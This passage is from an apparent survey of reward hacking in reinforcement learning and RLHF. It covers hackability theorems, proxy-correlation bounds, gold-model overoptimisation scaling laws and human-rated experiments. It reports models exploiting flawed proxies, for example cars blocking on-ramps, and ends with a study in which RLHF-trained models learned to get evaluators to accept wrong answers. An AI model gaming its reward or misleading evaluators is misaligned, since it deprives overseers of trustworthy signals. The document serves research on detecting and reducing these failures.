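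In tasks with many steps, visit counts replace the probabilities. They record how often a policy takes each action in each state, usually with less weight on later visits. A policy's average reward is the sum of each action's reward times its visit count, so it is again linear, this time in the visit counts. If two non-constant rewards rank some policies differently, some small change in the visit counts raises one average reward and lowers the other. Any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction will therefore contain two policies that these rewards rank in opposite orders.

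Skalse and colleagues prove that the set of all randomised policies has room for small changes in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over that set, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The same is true over the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy and over the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both also have room for small changes.

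Finite sets of policies, such as the robot's fixed plans, are an exception. Skalse and colleagues argue that these sets always have some imperfect, non-constant, unhackable proxy. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. This process passes through a reward under which two policies tie but no pair has yet changed places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and their true values differ, a non-constant proxy ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

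The exception is of limited use to a developer. The proof starts from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have, and it shows only that some safe proxy exists, not that a given proxy is safe. There may also be few safe proxies. In one tiny environment with four fixed policies, a proxy could simplify the true ranking by making two policies tie, but only for two of the six pairs. The exception also applies only to finite sets of policies. That covers a developer choosing among ten finished models, but not reinforcement learning, which adjusts probabilities continuously.

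### Hackable proxies that do no harm

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. In the three-outcome example, the proxy that gives B only 3 points is hackable, yet an optimiser that maximises it will always pick A, the best outcome.

Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy only undervalues some excellent behaviour that training would never have found. Their example is a robot that fails to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also counts differences in true reward that are too small to matter. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem implies that these rewards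 are almost certainly hackable, but not that optimising them is unsafe.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of a hackable proxy that starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The proxy is hackable if maximising it can give a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

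In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed was the proxy for short commutes. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and r the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

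true gain ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which, like KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of each action's probability in a given situation under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. For example, if the new policy gives only answers from a group that used to come up one time in a hundred, and each of those answers has become 100 times more likely, χ² is 99.

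The bound comes from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of policy with divergence χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. Any part of the proxy's gain g that the remainder can't account for must come from the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this guarantee weak and compute the worst case over every true reward that has the given correlation:

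true gain ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This bound is higher wherever the two differ, but both become positive when g² exceeds (1 − r²)χ². It can therefore guarantee a larger gain, but only where the other bound already guarantees some gain. The table shows this bound for a proxy with a correlation of 0.95 and normally distributed scores, when a developer keeps only the top-scoring outputs.

| Outputs kept | χ² | Gain in score | Worst-case change in true reward |
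|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | +0.57 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | +0.91 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −0.46 |
| Top thousandth | 999 | 3.37 | −6.6 |

The negative figures mean that harm is possible but not certain. A correlation of 0.95 guarantees an improvement for a developer who keeps the top tenth, but not for one who keeps the top hundredth. Both bounds also require the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does. If it does anything else, as Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

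### Staying close to the reference policy

Based on this guarantee, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward as a penalty, using a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker. This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways.

The χ² divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when a policy makes some outputs far more common. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, the policy made its most overrated outputs ten million times more common, which gave a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100.

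The penalty covers both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it chooses in them. In a simulator of insulin treatment, one policy's actions were close to the reference policy's, with slightly less insulin at each step, but over time these small differences took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot giving a single answer, measuring distance from the reference policy by actions alone is the same as measuring it by situations and actions together.

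Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, in a toy gridworld, and on a language model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy. In the insulin simulator, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the reference policy and −599 without a penalty. The new penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward itself, while a KL penalty on actions alone gave −73.4.

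In the pandemic simulator, the penalties avoided harm but gave up most of the possible benefit. The best result was −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the reference policy and −2.7 for training on the true reward. For the language model, the χ² penalty scored 16.94, only slightly higher than the KL penalty's 16.81. The penalty results use, for each method, the strength that scored best on the true reward. A developer outside an experiment couldn't choose the strength this way, so the results show what such a penalty can achieve rather than what a developer would typically get.

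Defining reward hacking relative to a reference policy also has drawbacks. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that doing worse than a very good reference policy may not be harmful, and that a single baseline cannot separate a slight shortfall from a severe one. The definition also misses some overoptimisation. If true performance rises far above the reference policy's and then loses most of that gain, it still doesn't count as reward hacking.

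### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how true reward can rise and then fall during a single training run. They treat each reward function as an arrow in the space of visit counts, pointing in the direction that increases the reward fastest, and measure the angle between the arrows for the proxy and the true reward. An angle of zero means the two rank all policies identically. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a step straight along the proxy's arrow also raises the true reward. But a policy can't keep moving in a straight line forever, because its visit counts have limits.

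A two-dimensional example shows what can happen when optimisation reaches a resource limit. An assistant has six hours to write a report. Each checked fact takes two hours and each page of polished prose takes one. The reader wants only facts, but the proxy gives one point for each fact and one for each page, so its arrow points 45 degrees away from the reader's. Starting from nothing, an optimiser that follows the proxy's arrow adds facts and pages in equal amounts until the time runs out, at two facts and two pages, for a score of 4. After that, it can raise the score only by dropping facts, because each dropped fact loses one point but frees enough time for two pages. It ends with six pages and no facts, for a score of 6.

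If a page earns only 0.4 points, the angle falls to about 22 degrees. Once the time runs out, replacing a fact with two pages loses 1 point and gains 0.8, so the optimiser drops pages instead and ends with three facts, the best possible result. Maximising the proxy gives the best report when a page earns less than 0.5 points, an angle of about 27 degrees, and the worst report when it earns more. Every proxy that gives any points for pages is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, including those that lead to the best report.

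With more states and actions there are many limits, and the path may turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues show that, on the steepest path, the proxy gains less per unit of distance after each turn. The path is then closer to a right angle with the proxy's arrow, which makes it easier for the true reward to fall, so a decline becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

They looked for such declines in small simulated environments, including gridworlds and randomly generated ones, using random true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real training runs. The results do show that optimising an imperfect proxy need not lead to a decline.

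The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, its angle with the true reward's arrow is at most φ + θ, and the true reward can fall only if that exceeds 90 degrees. The developer should therefore stop as soon as

cos φ < sin θ

where cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a share of the most it could be.

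With one point a page, this rule stops the assistant at two facts, the peak of its path. With 0.4 points a page, it stops the assistant at two and a half facts, although continuing would have led to three. It stops early because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle, and some of those rewards would have fallen if the assistant had continued.

The rule prevented every decline in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. They suggest using it where avoiding a decline is essential. A developer needs an upper limit on the angle, which expert judgements of the true reward could help to estimate. If the real angle exceeds this limit, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

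### Omitted features that share resources

The assistant lost its facts because facts and polish drew on the same six hours. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the general case. In their model, people care about several features of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, utility starts at 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four values are 5. But the proxy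 is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which lowers utility to 14.1.

The omitted features lose everything because a little more can always be taken from them. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the system can reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, any fixed proxy that omits a feature will eventually bring utility below any level one cares to name, whatever optimiser the developer uses. Roughly, the conditions are that

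- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and
- at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to outweigh all the gains.

The second condition limits the result. In the recommendation example, utility never falls below 14.1 because the best state for the proxy leaves the omitted features at zero. The argument also does not apply to an omitted feature that shares no resources with the rest. An incomplete proxy is most dangerous when the omitted features compete for resources with the included ones and can decrease a lot.

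Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to safely optimise a proxy that omits some of the features people value. If the system leaves every omitted feature unchanged, and the proxy correctly values the others, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the system would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Alternatively, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals with one built around the features that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the system changes the world slowly compared with those intervals, and only if it never sacrifices an omitted feature for nothing. Without that last assumption, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the system off immediately.

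### Low error on the training data

Fluri, Lang and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still lead to a policy with high regret. Measuring a reward model's error may therefore give developers false reassurance that it is safer than a hand-written proxy. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy. According to Marklund and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues divide this shortfall by the gap between the best and worst policies, so 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst.

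A reward model can have a small average error on the starting policy's answers and still lead to high regret when a policy is optimised against it. In an invented example, a reward model scores every answer correctly except the worst one, which it overrates by 10 points, enough to rank it first. The starting policy gives that answer once in a million times, so the root-mean-square error on its answers is 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. A policy that maximises the score gives that worst answer every time, so its regret is 1, the maximum.

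A policy's average error can be as much as √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's data, where χ² is the divergence between the two policies. Here that factor is 1,000, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 points allows an average error of up to 10 points. A smaller training error lowers this limit, but it has to be extremely small to protect against outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. The reward model is still a valid proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it is almost perfectly correlated with the true reward on its training data.

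### Errors that an optimiser cannot exploit

None of this means that every flawed proxy fails. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount:

proxy reward = true reward + c

Even if the constant c is a thousand points, the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n sampling selects the same output as it would with the true reward. But the offset must be the same for every complete output. If the proxy adds a point at every time step of a game and the player can prolong the game, the total offset depends on the game's length, and stalling raises the score.

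Whether a proxy is safe to optimise depends on whether its errors lie where the optimiser can go, and the distance from the starting policy alone does not determine that. In another of Wahi's examples, a starting policy picks three outputs equally often. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second one 1 point. One new policy picks the first output 70 percent of the time and the others 15 percent each. It has moved 0.28 nats from the starting policy, and its average overestimate has fallen from 0.33 to 0.15. A second policy has moved only 0.013 nats, but its average overestimate has risen to 0.40 because it picks the overrated output 40 percent of the time.

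Proxy errors on common outputs can lower the true reward after very little optimisation. Wahi also describes a policy with five possible outputs. One of them is worthless, but it makes up half of all answers and has the highest proxy score. The mean true reward starts at 0.31 and falls to 0.18 if a developer draws two answers and keeps the one with the higher proxy score.

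## Controlled experiments with an artificial true objective

The effect of optimising against a particular reward model depends on where the model's errors lie, so researchers can't derive it mathematically. They have to optimise a policy against the reward model and measure true performance at many points along the way. This is expensive with human judges, because performance differs only slightly between neighbouring points and each point needs a large number of comparisons.

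In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a large reward model, which they call the gold model. They define its score as the true objective and train smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. Experimenters can calculate both scores for any answer, so they can see the gap between them at every stage of optimisation.

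### The gold-model design

The prompts were instructions of the kind OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT, an early model that follows users' requests. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model that had already learned from human demonstrations wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. The gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them reserved for testing.
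3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned to predict these preferences.
4. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning optimised the policy against one of the proxies. The gold model scored the results but had no influence on them.

Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1. Most of their experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

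### The fitted curves

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found a formula for the gold score under each method:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy. The coefficients α and β are fitted to each proxy's curve. A larger α makes the score climb faster, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues found these formulas empirically, by trying several forms, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

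Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

For reinforcement learning,

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For example, if best-of-n sampling had the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples.

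| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The top of the curve is flat, so a developer who overshoots by a factor of seven loses only 0.05. At 60,000 samples, a third of the gain is lost, but the answers are still much better than the starting policy's. The gain would disappear at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples.

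With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when d = e (a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats) and returns to zero at about 55 nats.

In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it. Best-of-n always draws from the starting policy, and its divergence grows roughly as ln n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a different amount of optimisation under each method. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

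### The advance prediction

A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves, so a good fit proves little. Gao and colleagues ran a better test for best-of-n sampling. They chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. The test was less demanding than the sixtyfold increase in samples suggests, because d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning curves from low divergences to higher ones, but they had not chosen the formula for those curves in advance.

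They calculated the divergence for best-of-n sampling with the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves to be an upper bound. The formula can overestimate the divergence when a model gives the same answer in many samples. If the model already gives the best answer a tenth of the time, always choosing that answer produces a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however large n is. Long answers seldom repeat word for word, so the formula was probably close to the true divergence here.

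### Why random error can't explain the fall

If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the regression formula given earlier would apply, and the gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose. The highest of n normal draws averages about 1.3 times d for any n between 10 and 10,000. The gold score would therefore rise almost linearly with d, and β would be close to zero.

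The measured curves bend down. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution, such as a heavy-tailed one, or something besides noise contributed. They think the main cause was that optimisation pushed the answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

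They also attribute each coefficient to a separate cause, saying that noise keeps α low and failures on unfamiliar answers produce β. The experiment shows that the errors were not simple noise, but it doesn't test this explanation. Fitting a curve with two coefficients can't show what each one represents.

### What changed the outcome

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and later peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy size, and β fell as the proxies grew. Even a small drop in β matters because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak from a proxy's size.

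More comparison data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained almost nothing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

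Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and newer experiments, including one described below, suggest the opposite.

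A KL penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. A developer could therefore have achieved as good a gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

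### Retraining the proxy between rounds

The fitted curve also gives a forecast for a common practice, in which developers collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. The benefit of each extra round shrinks: a second round adds 0.69βd, and a fourth adds only 0.29βd.

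In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, but some overoptimisation remained. The gains had begun to level off after three rounds.

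This matches the forecast only in outline. The most reliable method in these experiments returned to the original policy at the start of each round, while the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, an effect for which the formula has no term.

### Training directly on preferences

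Some methods dispense with the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the fact that, under a KL penalty of strength b, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/b) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Turning this round, any policy implies a reward,

r(x, y) = b ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

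DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy until the model predicts people's choices. This makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation occurs even without a proxy to exploit. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold score, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summary in the dataset.

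Performance again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that performance rises and then falls than they are for any exact formula.

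The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once. The largest was much less prone to it, and under IPO it showed little or none. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the earlier experiments, because in these methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The best fit gives A and B equal probability, but that could mean half each or almost nothing each, with nearly all the probability on C. The training objective scores both policies equally. In a small simulated task, all three methods also gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

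### Replications with open and newer models

The original experiment used GPT-3 models that outsiders couldn't inspect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced its main trends with openly available models. They also reversed a quarter of the preference labels because human raters often disagree. Without this noise, they struggled to detect a decline under best-of-n sampling, even at 12,500 samples.

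Two of Coste and colleagues' results qualify those of Gao and colleagues, who had found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds, and the one with the highest error did not overoptimise, while some with lower errors did. They also found that a strong enough KL penalty eliminated the decline but considerably reduced performance. This is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, if it halted the policy before it reached its best point.

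Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the effect of data, for which the original experiment had found no clean formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They argue that two ceilings limit the gain. A policy that has moved K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score. And M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so no method can expect to do better than choosing the best of those. If every answer suits the prompt, this second ceiling is

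σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M))

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Increasing divergence from the starting policy beyond what the data can support offers no prospect of a larger gain.

Their measurements fit this pattern. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 samples, for proxies trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation. On that curve, half of the total improvement comes from the first 10,000 or so comparisons. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The pattern held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

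The curve is smooth from 600 comparisons onward, which also makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely, though the older models may have had one. But Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. A copy of each model acted as the proxy judge, and a stronger Claude Opus model gave the expert score, out of 100. When the policies were trained on the proxy's scores, the expert score rose at first, then declined within a few hundred training steps. Before the decline, it had risen by about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans.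 Training directly on the expert's scores gained 39 and 18 points, so the proxy had delivered only 8 percent of the possible gain for stories and 39 percent for plans. The turning point varied considerably between runs, so a developer can't use one run to decide when to stop the next.

The same pattern appears with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks an answer against. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell to about 28 percent by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

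### Accurate judges that train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the proxy, the policy and the length of training together, using Qwen3 models that write fiction. Their gold model has 32 billion parameters. The proxies are judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compare two stories. Some judges reason before giving a verdict, and others answer at once.

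The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched pairs, the judge that answered immediately trained the policy with the higher peak gold rating. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. One version of a reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent. Accuracy on existing stories is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be when a policy is optimised against it. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the worse results.

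Larger judges generally helped, as in the original experiment, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Under a reasoning judge of fixed size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the smaller ones were still improving near the end of training. Larger policies seem to exploit the judge faster, but a larger policy may simply move further from its starting point with each step. Raychev and colleagues located these peaks by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved.

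The gold rating did not decline in every run. When Raychev and colleagues varied the restraint on a policy trained by a judge that answers at once, the weakest restraint gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. Within the range of restraint they tested, more optimisation still produced better stories by the gold model's standard.

### The gold model as a stand-in for people

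Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the top answer was a muddled description of a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. That drop is ordinary overoptimisation, but at n = 30,000 the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

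A gold model can therefore be wrong in the same way as a proxy, and the experiments count its mistakes as true performance. They measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so they miss any difference between the gold model and what people want. In the earlier example of the hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, the human judgements were wrong, so a proxy that matched them perfectly would still have failed.

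In the fiction experiments, the gold model, which learned from people's votes on Reddit stories, gave high ratings to repetitive work. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that answers immediately, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best point opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also asked a different model to compare stories trained by the two kinds of judge. It preferred those from the judges that answer immediately in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking.

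Gold and proxy models often share an architecture, and in the fiction experiments they come from the same model series. Training a proxy to match such a gold model may be easier than training it to match a person, in which case the experiments understate the problem. The original labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas Coste and colleagues cite agreement of only 60 to 75 percent between human annotators. However, a gold model may score unusual answers wrongly, so part of a measured decline could be its error rather than a real loss of quality.

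Gao and colleagues expect that their fitted curves might break down for more capable systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The models they tested could not do this.

Few experiments have avoided these limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on overoptimisation used synthetic judges, because such studies need continual evaluation during training. The paper also describes a more realistic test, with a reward model trained on a public preference dataset, but that test uses GPT-4o in place of human judges.

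## Training experiments checked against people and separate tests

Two years before the first gold-model study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran an experiment with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they trained OpenAI language models to summarise Reddit posts, then asked people to judge the summaries as training optimised more strongly for a reward model's score.

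### Summaries rated by people

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on labellers' choices of the better summary in each of about 65,000 pairs. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the policy close to a model trained to imitate the summaries that the posts' writers wrote. They measured quality as the share of the policy's summaries that labellers preferred to the writer's own.

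Moderate optimisation against the proxy worked well. People preferred the summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the writers' summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 points.

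Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of increasing optimisation by training several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an earlier version of their reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked more. With further optimisation, people's ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the reward model was "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less. This is a strong Goodhart effect in human ratings, though the evidence comes from one reward model.

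The quality of the proxy affected where the decline began. Stiennon and colleagues also used the same optimiser, best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 samples, on their reward models and on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

Training also made the scores less informative. On summaries from the imitation models, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57 percent of the time, but on summaries from the trained policy it did no better than chance. The largest reward model's agreement with labellers fell from about 70 to 62 percent. Part of the decline may have come from harder comparisons, since labellers also agreed less with one another about the trained policy's summaries.

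Consistent mistakes are a bigger danger than such disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues mention an earlier project in which labellers liked the summaries but researchers thought they were fairly poor. They responded by training their labellers closely. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

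In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for consistent mistakes of this kind. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the second task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and they did not know whether an answer came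 from the model before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly wrote a couple of simple tests. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

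| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions can't explain the rise.

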